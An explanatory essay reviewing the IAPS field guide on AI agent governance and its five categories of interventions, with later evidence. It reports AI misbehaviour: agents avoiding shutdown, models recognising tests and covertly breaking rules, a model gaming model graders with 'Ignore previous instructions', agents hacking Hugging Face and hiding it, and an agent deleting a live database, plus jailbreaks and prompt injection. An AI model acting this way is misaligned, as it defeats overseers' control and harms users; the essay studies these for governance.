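# The taxonomy of AI agent governance interventions in the IAPS field guide

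## The five categories, who would act, and what the authors call neglected

An AI agent is an AI system that can pursue goals in the world on its own, with little or no explicit instruction about how. For example, an agent can log in and move a user's hospital appointment, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. AI agent governance is a young field concerned with how people should build, run, monitor and stop such systems, and who is responsible for the damage when one goes wrong.

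Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz surveyed the field in *AI Agent Governance*, a guide that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published on 17 April 2025. The core of the guide is a list of twenty example agent interventions in five categories. The guide defines an agent intervention as any measure, practice or mechanism that prevents, mitigates or manages risks from agents.

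The authors collected the examples from a literature review and expert interviews, and they note that many of the ideas draw on finance and autonomous vehicles, where people already manage something like an agent. The list is therefore a collection of other people's proposals, and it comes from a small group of people. Four of the twenty (rollback infrastructure, agent IDs, activity logging and commitment devices) rest on papers with the same lead author, Alan Chan, whom the three authors also thank for feedback.

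### Why agents need governance of their own

Today's agents have two main parts. The foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, directs the agent's steps. The scaffolding is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act, for instance by turning its text into commands for a web browser. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Three other parties matter for governance. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts the agent to work and runs it, and the service provider, such as a payment company, supplies tools or infrastructure that the agent uses.

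The field guide rates a system as more agentic if its goals and surroundings are more complex, if it acts more directly without a human in between, and if it copes better with surprises. An image classifier scores low on all of these. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a computer for its user, scores higher.

Many of the worries about agents, such as safety, security, accountability and fairness, are familiar from AI in general, but Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz give four reasons for treating agents separately. First, an agent may carry out complex work for a user who never learns how it did the work, or even whether it did. The user is in roughly the position of an employer whose employee works out of sight, and the same questions arise about authority, loyalty and liability. Second, agents act through outside tools and systems. These can be routes to harm, but they also offer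 a means of control, because the company that runs a tool can refuse an agent's request. Third, agents interact with other agents and can collude, conflict or pass a fault along. One example is Morris II, a worm that spreads a malicious, self-copying prompt from one AI email assistant to the next. Fourth, agents can help to govern. They work fast and persistently, so a trusted agent might monitor other agents and step in where a human would be too slow.

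The point about agents interacting with other agents was largely a forecast in 2025, and inside companies it still is. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on consultations with industry to describe the market in mid-2026. They found that companies have many agents but rarely connect them deliberately, although one exception is coding tools that start several worker agents at once. They also found that consumers' agents were beginning to use services that companies had built for people.

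The point about work out of sight matters much more now, because the guide's performance figures, most of them compiled in December 2024, are out of date. Agents then matched people on software tasks of about half an hour and finished fewer than a fifth of the tasks that took a person an hour or more. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, agents solved 20.8% of the shorter problems, 4.8% of those taking one to four hours, and none of the longer ones.

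METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon," the length, in a human expert's working time, of the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, about twelve. The Opus 4.6 estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks that long. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from METR's latest update that by November 2026 the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The field guide had cited a doubling time of seven months. Starting from one hour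 in April 2025, that rate gives between six and seven hours by November 2026, well short of a working week.

Faisal reports, however, that no model met METR's standard on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. METR's own staff also find that measurement gets harder as models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Neither point helps the principal much. Someone who delegates an hour of work can read through everything the agent did, but few people will do that for a week of work.

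### How the sorting works

The authors sort measures first by intended outcome. They then separate technical measures, which change the design of an agent or the systems around it, from policy and legal measures, which set rules, norms and lines of accountability.

A technical measure can apply at one of three layers. The model layer is the foundation model. The system layer is the scaffolding and whatever else connects the model to users and tools. The ecosystem layer is everything outside that the agent deals with, including payment networks, web browsers, physical machinery and other agents. The field guide takes these layers from *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop held in May 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants spent most of the workshop on the system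 and ecosystem layers. They thought that work on the model could so far make bad behaviour rarer but could not rule out any action. They found the ecosystem especially interesting because the companies that build and sell agents are not the main ones shaping it.

The IAPS guide probably draws on the workshop for more than its layers. Toner and colleagues also started from five objectives: innovation, visibility, control, trustworthiness, and security and privacy. The guide keeps two of those names unchanged. Trustworthiness, which the workshop defined as acting in line with the user's intent, is close to what the guide calls alignment. The guide drops support for innovation and adds societal integration. The table gives the five categories as the guide describes them, with the layer and the implementer where the guide names them.

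| Category | Intended outcome | Example measures | Layer | Likely implementer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agents act in line with a principal's values, intentions and interests, and people have grounds to trust that they do | Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together); aligning agents' attitudes to risk; paraphrasing model outputs to remove hidden reasoning; alignment evaluations | Model | Developers; also users, who can retrain open models |
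| Control | Agents stay within set boundaries and cannot carry out harmful actions | Rollback infrastructure (to undo actions); shutdown and interruption mechanisms; restricting actions and tools; control protocols and evaluations | System and ecosystem | Deployers and service providers; users, where a person approves steps |
| Visibility | Humans can observe and understand what agents do and can do | Agent IDs; activity logging; evaluations of agents' ability to cooperate; reward reports (documents on how training rewards an agent) | None named | Developers run tests; deployers see inputs and outputs; service providers see requests |
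| Security and robustness | Agents withstand outside threats, keep data safe and work reliably in bad conditions | Access control; adversarial robustness testing; sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment); rapid response to new attacks | None named | None named |
| Societal integration | Agents fit into social, political and economic life over the long term, with clear accountability and less risk of inequality or concentrated power | Liability regimes; commitment devices (ways to bind an agent to a promise); equitable access schemes; law-following agents | None named; often laws, standards and industry practice | None named |

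The last column, on who would act, is the weakest. The field guide assigns alignment mainly to developers, because most of the work happens during training. For control, it names deployers, service providers and, for some checks, users. It is less specific about visibility, where it mostly describes who can already see what. It assigns nobody to the last two categories. This is a problem for security, because the four examples clearly fall to different parties. The company that sells an agent would normally decide who may use it, for instance, while the deployer would often build the sandbox. The field guide describes an equitable access scheme only as an institutional arrangement, without saying who would be responsible for it. Elsewhere, it acknowledges the general problem by listing developers, service providers, users, regulators and future agents as parties with different opportunities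 and incentives to act, and by calling for a better understanding of who could do what.

The split between technical measures and rules is not firm, because the same limit can be either. Take, for example, a rule that an agent may not spend more than $500 without a person's approval. The IAPS field guide lists this kind of limit under policy, as best-practice guidance. A deployer could also write it into the agent's scaffolding, which would hold the payment until somebody approved it, or a payment company could decline the transaction, which would put the limit in the ecosystem layer. Even when code enforces the limit, the rule gives the deployer a reason to install the code and leave it switched on, and it gives everyone else a standard to cite if the deployer does not.

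Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz call their scheme one way among others to classify measures, say that the list is not comprehensive, and warn that a single measure may serve several purposes. For example, they describe law-following AI as a specific form of alignment work but file it under societal integration. The guide puts access control under security, whereas Toner and colleagues list it under both control (the agent must prove its authority to act) and security and privacy (the person giving orders must prove theirs). Any count of measures by category to see where the effort goes will depend on such choices.

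Measures in one category can help or hinder those in another. The IAPS field guide notes that a liability regime is easier to run when technical measures let a court see what an agent did. But visibility and control can conflict with privacy and security, a trade-off the 2024 workshop had already described. A log that lets an investigator reconstruct an agent's actions also holds its user's private information, which police could get with a warrant and hackers could steal from the company's servers. How bad the conflict gets depends on the design, especially what the log holds and who may read it. The five categories don't help with that choice because each names something desirable.

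*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts interventions differently, by where they act. Its "system-level" safeguards cover both the model and the scaffolding, and its "agent infrastructure" corresponds to the ecosystem layer. It adds the user interface as a third place, arguing that users can neither see nor steer what happens in the other two. From 22 existing agent systems, it draws six design patterns that a regulator could require, such as a memory that users can inspect and edit, or a display that shows whether an agent's sandbox is still intact. Unlike the IAPS field guide, it also proposes a rule for priorities, which is to regulate first what developers have the least commercial reason to build. For example, many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox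 is intact.

Reid and colleagues come closest to filling the empty cells in the table. They sort controls by function. Some prevent a failure, some limit the damage once it has begun, some check that other controls work, and some, such as identity and logging, are needed for the rest to work. They also ask who can act in each setting. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can impose any control it likes. When several organisations share a platform, much depends on the rules they have agreed. On the open internet no one is in charge, and many controls need collective action. This scheme is more useful to a deployer than a list of outcomes, though it covers only failures that arise between agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead classifies the agents by dimensions of agency, so that governance can differ by kind of agent.

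### What the authors call neglected

The field guide calls agent governance as a whole "neglected" compared with other areas of AI governance. It says only a few researchers work on it, mainly in civil society organisations, public research institutes and the leading AI companies. Funding is tiny compared with the money that goes into building agents. That comparison rests on examples, setting individual start-ups that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars against a British government grants programme, a foundation's research grants and a conference workshop. Many of the governance measures existed mainly as ideas, and the guide identified significant gaps in the understanding of how to implement them.

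The field guide ends with six open questions. How can people evaluate agents' performance and risks as agents become more autonomous and complex? Which technical, legal and policy measures should people use? How can societies share the benefits of agents fairly? What would widespread adoption of agents do to politics and the economy? How must existing law and policy change? What part should agents play in governance?

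These questions fit the five categories only loosely. Evaluation is the first question but has no category of its own, and various tests appear under alignment, control, visibility and security. Governance by agents also has no category and appears mainly in the control example of a trusted monitor that watches another agent. The authors do not rank the categories by neglect, so a funder can't learn from the guide whether agent IDs or liability law needs the money more.

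Readers have interpreted the list differently. The law firm Baker Botts presented it as current best practice. The field guide describes the measures as "largely untested avenues", so a company that adopted them because of the law firm's label would be treating proposals as proven methods. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, repeats the guide's judgment that the field is "in its infancy" and adds inclusivity, visibility and liability as three pillars. The ITU uses inclusivity to mean that workers, civil-society groups and governments in the Global South should have a say in what agents log and when they may operate. The closest of the guide's twenty measures is equitable access, which concerns who gets to use agents. Reid and colleagues list the guide as reputable guidance on single agents, alongside documents from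 Singapore and from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

Official attention to agent governance has grown since April 2025. Singapore released a governance framework for agents in January 2026. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on agent identity. That month NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. Research agendas have multiplied too. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* contains 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones, and advises policymakers to gather evidence, for instance in supervised trials, before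 they write prescriptive rules.

Peer-reviewed evidence has been slower to appear than guidance. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched the literature from 2020 to 2025 and ended with 21 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them conceptual, legal or technical proposals. They labelled one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views on agents in business processes. But they excluded 33 papers and reports for lack of formal peer review, and much of the technical work on AI appears first, or only, in that form.

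## Alignment and control

Alignment changes what an agent tends to do, while control sets external limits that should hold even when the agent tends to do the wrong thing. A company does both when it looks for an honest bookkeeper and still requires a second signature on large cheques. In the IAPS field guide, Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz describe control as a safety net in case the developer has failed to align the agent or an attacker has hijacked an agent that was behaving well.

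### Why training on human ratings may not carry over

When the guide appeared, the leading AI companies aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, the developer turns the ratings into a reward signal, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests this way.

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz doubt that the method will work as well for agents. Their most concrete evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), who found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat would often carry them out when run as agents. Attacks also seemed to work better on agents that use a web browser. These included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, and a technique that removes the internal signal behind refusals from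 the model.

A human rater can judge a paragraph in a minute but can hardly judge work that took an agent thousands of steps, and a model trained on human ratings may do no better. A more capable agent might also learn to avoid triggering a safety mechanism that would keep it from its goal, in which case the ratings would reward it for appearing to behave well.

The evidence on refusals comes from 2024 models, and developers can add agent tasks to their training, so that problem may shrink. But judging agents' work gets harder as they take on longer tasks.

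### Two cars and an ambulance

Even if a developer aligns each agent well, the agents may still fail together. As evidence, the guide cites a simulation in which, by its account, two self-driving cars with different rules for yielding crashed in 77.5% of runs. The percentage is correct, but no cars crashed in the simulation.

The simulation comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the US rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a rule of moving left, which they give as the Indian convention. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the simulated scene in words, and each copy replied with an action such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.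 This happened in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 when neither copy had special training.

The result supports the guide's general point. Each copy had learned a good rule, and the failures came from combining the two rules, so testing either copy alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The experiment does not give a crash rate for real cars. Hammond and colleagues call it simple and say it may not reflect cases with complex sensors or continuous steering. They also report no runs in which both copies had learned the same rule, so some of the failures could have happened because the extra training made the copies worse at driving in general.

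The copies also had no chance to agree on a side beforehand. Agents that share a goal and can communicate can coordinate easily if one announces its move and the others follow. Hammond and colleagues therefore see the main danger in cases where agents have no time to communicate or where communicating takes too many resources, and they expect this kind of failure to become rarer as models improve.

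One of the guide's four alignment examples, multi-agent reinforcement learning, addresses the problem directly. Several agents act in a shared environment, and each adjusts its behaviour according to its own reward. Because each agent's actions affect the others, they learn to adapt to one another. Köster and colleagues (2020) trained agents this way that settled on conventions and could switch between them, even when this worked somewhat against their own objectives. However, it can be hard to tell which agent's action produced a good result. The method also helps most when the agents train together, and agents from different companies may not meet until after deployment.

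### Whose attitude to risk

An agent can also fail its user by taking risks the user would not take. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payoff worth 3 to its user and a coin flip that gains 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. On average the flip is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5, so an agent that maximises the average takes it. A cautious user may still prefer the sure 3, because the flip loses half the time. The user's goals and the odds do not determine which option is right for the user, which is why *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) treats the attitude to risk as something to align separately.

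One theory they discuss, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, shows what a setting for this attitude could look like. It takes the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible gain over it, multiplied by a weight r that depends on the probability of that gain. For the coin flip, this gives −1 + 11r. A risk-neutral agent sets r to the probability itself, 0.5, and values the flip at 4.5, as before. A cautious agent might square the probability, which makes r 0.25 and the flip worth only 1.75, so it takes the sure 3. An agent prefers the flip only when r is above 4/11, or about 0.36.

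The setting matters because most people are not risk-neutral. In experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

Calibrating an agent to its user's attitude to risk would take three steps: collecting the user's choices or statements about uncertain situations, fitting a model of the attitude behind them, and using the model to pick actions the user would approve of. Clatterbuck and colleagues find serious problems with the first step. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but the answers vary with the stakes, the probabilities and the context, and they predict real choices poorly. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in people's actual behaviour and in their general descriptions of how much risk they accept, although such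 descriptions are coarse. This favours imitation learning, in which a model learns from the user's real choices, or plain verbal instructions. Consistent with this advice, the guide's fictional financial adviser, FinanceBuddy, begins by surveying its client's general tolerance for risk.

It is less clear whether FinanceBuddy should match its client's attitude to risk at all. A saver who always picks the safest investment will probably have much less at retirement than one who accepts some risk, and human advisers often steer clients away from such caution. A self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to speed, either. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that represent a user, for instance by writing emails in the user's name, from agents that serve as tools, for which the developer might reasonably set the level of risk.

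Whether agents should match their users' attitudes to risk depends largely on whether people value their caution for its own sake. An adviser might secretly gamble a cautious client's savings and win. If the client has still lost something, agents should match their users, but if only the money matters, an agent with a different attitude and better results may serve the client well. The paper describes these choices but presents no agent built to test them.

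### Checking whether alignment worked

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. People can use this reasoning to check the models, unless a model encodes hidden information in its choice of words. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) proposed having a second model paraphrase the reasoning to remove any hidden code while preserving the meaning.

Alignment evaluations test an agent's behaviour directly, by putting it in a situation where it could gain from misbehaving and observing what it does. The guide's example is reward tampering, where an agent interferes with whatever measures its success instead of doing the task.

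In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, on 120 texts which mentioned that phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" can trick language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When the prompt said that another model would do the scoring, about 4% of its reviews used the trick successfully and received a score of 1,000. When the prompt said that a person would do the scoring, it never tried the trick.

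Behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use only if the model treats the two alike, and larger models can often tell that they are in a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests.

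Misbehavior in a test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better unobserved. But good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as models get better at recognizing tests. This is a practical argument for control measures, at least those that work regardless of the agent's inclinations.

### Undoing and stopping

Rollback infrastructure limits damage by reversing actions that have already been taken. It needs a mechanism for reversing an action and a way to request the reversal. Banks have both, so a customer can report a fraudulent payment and the bank can void it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending rollbacks to much of what agents do. The operator of a messaging channel could withdraw a message that carries a worm before more agents read it. Two users could let their agents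 trade on the condition that the deal is void if one agent is found to have tricked the other.

Software for building agents already offers limited rollback. LangGraph, for example, saves checkpoints that let a developer interrupt an agent's run and replay it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Going back to a checkpoint restores the agent's own state, but it does not unsend an email. No rollback can undo an injury caused by a robot or make a thief forget a leaked file they have read. For physical harm, Chan and colleagues suggest preventing the action or compensating the victim.

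Even when an agent's actions can be undone, someone has to pay for it. Online shops will struggle to predict demand if agents' orders are cancelled at unpredictable rates, and reviewing requests to undo actions takes labour. Chan and colleagues think that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh these costs, as US law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card transactions. They also warn of moral hazard, because users who can reverse mistakes have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build good oversight. Insurance with premiums and deductibles would make both groups pay part of the cost. A company can benefit from adopting rollback for its own records even if no other company does.

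A shutdown mechanism stops an agent temporarily or permanently. An abrupt stop is simple, but it may interrupt a critical job or cause other systems that depend on the agent to fail. In an orderly shutdown, the agent first completes or winds down its essential tasks. A timeout stops the agent after a set period or a set number of actions, such as calls to outside services, so it works even if nobody has noticed a problem.

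An orderly shutdown requires the agent to cooperate while it winds down, a weakness that an abrupt shutdown lacks. In the guide's example, which assumes this cooperation, a fictional forum moderator called Sentinel detects that it is flagging unusually many posts, pauses its own removals and writes a summary for the human moderators. A badly aligned agent might do none of this. An agent that pursues a goal even has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish the task once it is off.

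Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released on 14 September 2026, would require the company's in-house models never to resist correction or shutdown. It would also count any violation as a failure, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). If training follows that principle, a model gains nothing by breaking the code to complete a task. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, after which it would use the code to train its models, said Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. Suleyman called the matter urgent after some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

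In the guide's terms, the off switch is a control measure and Microsoft's code is an alignment measure. The code works only to the extent that training instils it in a model, and Microsoft will have to check whether it has done so with evaluations that the model may recognise as tests. A deployer therefore still needs a switch that works on a model that never learned the code.

### Limits, permissions and approvals

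The most direct control measure is to restrict what an agent can do. A deployer can bar it from accessing bank accounts, using the command line of a user's computer, or communicating with other agents.

Limits of this kind are now common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. Fifteen asked for approval before certain actions, and fourteen let users write policies for the agent to follow. None used a method popular with researchers, in which a second model checks each action against the user's original request. The survey relies on public documentation, so companies may run additional, undisclosed checks.

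All of these mechanisms require effort from the user, and approvals require the most. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. Wang and colleagues compare the effect to browser security warnings, which people learn to click away. Chan and colleagues similarly note that people may ignore an oversight tool's warnings if they are too frequent or too complex. A person who approves everything without reading it provides little control, although the log will record a human approval for each step.

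Users can stop the prompts by clicking "always allow", but this widens the agent's permissions, which are rarely narrowed again. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow them. They attribute a serious accident in July 2025 to overly broad boundaries: an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a development task because its settings let it write to live systems. Permissions can also spread between agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's software kits for building agents come with guardrails or permissions, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a deployer must add its own way to reduce permissions when one agent passes work to another.

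Many written policies that look like controls depend on alignment. In Claude Code and Cursor, users can write rules in ordinary language, but the same model that does the work has to interpret and obey them. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, could cause the model to break the rules. If software instead limits an agent to reading one folder, the limit holds regardless of the model's reasoning.

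The guide's control examples also include control protocols, which are procedures meant to keep a deployment safe even if the agent is deliberately deceptive. Control evaluations test whether these protocols would work. Automated checks could also relieve users of some decisions. Wang and colleagues favour software that approves low-risk actions automatically and asks a person about the rest. They cite RTBAS, a research system that blocked every targeted attack in controlled experiments while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 systems had adopted this approach.

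Wang and colleagues would still leave the final decision to people. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows, and an attacker who can trick the agent may be able to trick the model that guards it. These are good reasons to keep a person involved in risky decisions. Wang and colleagues also argue that so many companies would not have settled on human approval unless it worked better. This argument is weaker, because approval prompts are also easy to build and shift responsibility to the user who clicks them.

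## Visibility and security

The IAPS guide treats visibility as a condition for other measures. Deployers need information to apply their controls to the right agent, and regulators need it to enforce rules and trace an action back to its source. If an agent starts flooding an online forum with posts, for example, the forum's operator can block the account, but the agent may carry on elsewhere, and only its deployer can shut it down. Getting it shut down therefore requires knowing which agent it is and who runs it. Anyone seeking compensation also needs to know whose agent it was.

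The guide takes its two main visibility measures, agent IDs and activity logs, from two 2024 papers with Alan Chan as lead author. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It concentrates on agents already in use, because tests before release cannot show what happens after a user retrains an agent or connects it to new tools. It also proposes real-time monitoring, in which software flags or blocks an agent's bad actions as they happen. The guide mentions such monitoring but does not list it among its visibility examples. The guide's closest example, the trusted monitor, is in the control category.

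### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) compares an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. The AI equivalent of a single plane is an "instance", roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one.

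The ID has a unique identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part that all instances of a system share and one part specific to each instance. The attributes can be anything worth knowing about the agent. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with the system card (the developer's document on the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

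In the field guide's illustration, a fictional freelance writer named Sarah receives an email that seems to come from a client. She clicks an icon and learns that an agent called "WriteAssist-v2.3-Prospector" sent it. She can then look up the product and its developer, which is enough for her to decide whether to reply. But the label names only a version of a product, so if the email had been a scam, the label alone would not have shown whose agent sent it.

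Deployers are well placed to issue IDs because they run the agents and can usually see when a new instance starts. Under the proposal, a new chat gets a new ID, while a reopened chat keeps its old one because its history still affects the agent's behaviour. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs link back to its own.

Chan and colleagues use the example of a scam to show how these links could help. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different deployers. Each sub-agent presents its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links to the first agent and, with the deployers' help, to the user. The police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that issues none, unless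 the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one. Even if the deployer issues IDs, a user can break the link by copying the text of one chat into another.

Anyone who receives an ID has to check that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent and not another. Encrypted connections handle the first check and digital signatures the second. For the third, some standards tie a digital record to a particular output. But a genuine ID can still contain false information. OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have led to an outdated document.

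The paper recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A bank could slow down agents without an ID instead of turning them away. HTTPS, which lets a browser verify a website, spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it.

### Logs and other records

An ID shows which agent acted, and an activity log records some or all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A deployer can in principle log everything, while a service provider sees only the requests to its own service. The deployer's log is better for finding out why one agent misbehaved, and the provider's for seeing how agents in general affect the service.

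Some harms only become visible when somebody combines logs from different agents. Many agents raising prices together may be colluding, even though each price rise looks ordinary by itself. Other harms take years to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company's long-term benefit. If it is biased, the pattern might show only across many companies, after the original agent has stopped running. Logs may therefore need to be kept after an agent stops running.

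The amount of detail should depend on the risk. For a low-risk agent, a deployer might keep only summaries or samples. For an agent that trades on financial markets, Chan and colleagues suggest rules at least as strict as those for human traders.

Access to the logs can also vary in how much detail and how many records a reader sees. A researcher might receive only totals, for instance, while an investigator might obtain one named user's records after showing a compelling need. Identifiable records have a precedent in finance, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects personal information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across brokers.

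Some business customers want no logs, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Real-time monitoring is a partial substitute, because software can check an action against a rule without storing a record of it. This works for clear violations, such as exceeding a spending limit. It would miss a biased hiring agent, whose individual decisions might all look reasonable.

The guide's two remaining visibility examples produce information before deployment. One is evaluations of cooperation, which test how well agents work together, a skill that can help them finish a shared task or collude. These evaluations would complement tests of single agents, which cannot reveal failures like the blocked ambulance in the driving simulation. The guide calls for methods and metrics but does not name an established test.

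A reward report documents how a developer used reinforcement learning, including the feedback the agent received, the measures of success the developer chose and the reasons for choosing them. For the hiring agent, it might reveal that the developer rewarded the agent only for how long recruits stayed, so an outside reviewer could ask whether the agent had learned to avoid applicants likely to take parental leave. Reviewers could find that pattern in a log only after the agent had turned people away. However, a report written before deployment goes out of date if the developer keeps training the agent.

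### Privacy and concentrated power

The more people delegate to agents, the more an agent's records reveal about its user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of booking a flight. Website visits show that someone is looking at airlines. The instructions to an agent might also show that the person has a medical condition and a limited budget, and is travelling to a job interview their employer does not know about.

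Leaving the user's name off the ID only partly protects their privacy. Services that see the same ID can combine what they know about the user, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. Chan and colleagues say companies might use such profiles to steer an agent's purchases, and political actors might try to influence its user's vote. Services might also rank users by how risky their agents seem and unfairly exclude some of them.

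One reply is to share less, since, as Flanagan points out, a service can check that an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave it. A deployer could keep the link between ID and user to itself and reveal it only when the law requires. This protects the user from the airline, but the deployer's database is still exposed to hackers and governments, just as its logs are.

The other main objection is about the concentration of power. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, people will have to use those deployers, whatever their prices or privacy practices. Users who run open models themselves could lose access altogether. Cloud companies could monitor large deployments of such models, but Chan and colleagues warn that so few companies dominate the market that this would amount to monitoring much of society. The ITU similarly worries that a few cloud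 hubs in the Global North could control agent governance. It points to oversight boards and data trusts, in which people's representatives decide how others may use their data, as possible remedies.

Chan and colleagues would begin with voluntary standards and require IDs only for a few high-risk services. For people who run their own agents, they suggest a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites the certificates needed for HTTPS. This would keep the market open, but the IDs would prove less. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that a visitor has reached the right website, but the website may still be a scam. Similarly, a free agent ID could help a service recognise a returning agent but would not show that anyone had tested the agent.

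### How far practice has come

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what companies disclose. It looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It relied on public documents, websites and demos, and did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The results describe the market on 31 December 2025.

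For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing, which overstates the finding because an agent may disclose by default even if the practice is undocumented. The other nine agents may not always disclose. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave disclosure to their customers.

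Websites can recognise few of the agents. Only seven had published both the internet addresses they use and a stable "user agent" string, the label that software sends with each request to a website. Six used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local addresses, so they looked like human visitors. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where a request came from by checking the signature against a public key. As Staufer and colleagues describe it, the signature identifies the product, and the instance-level ID that Chan and colleagues proposed would also identify the individual instance.

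Some developers have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest product does not look at advertisements, so a shop that can recognise it may want to block it. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself, and later sued. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. An ID requirement would also affect competition by making it easier for websites to exclude agents they dislike.

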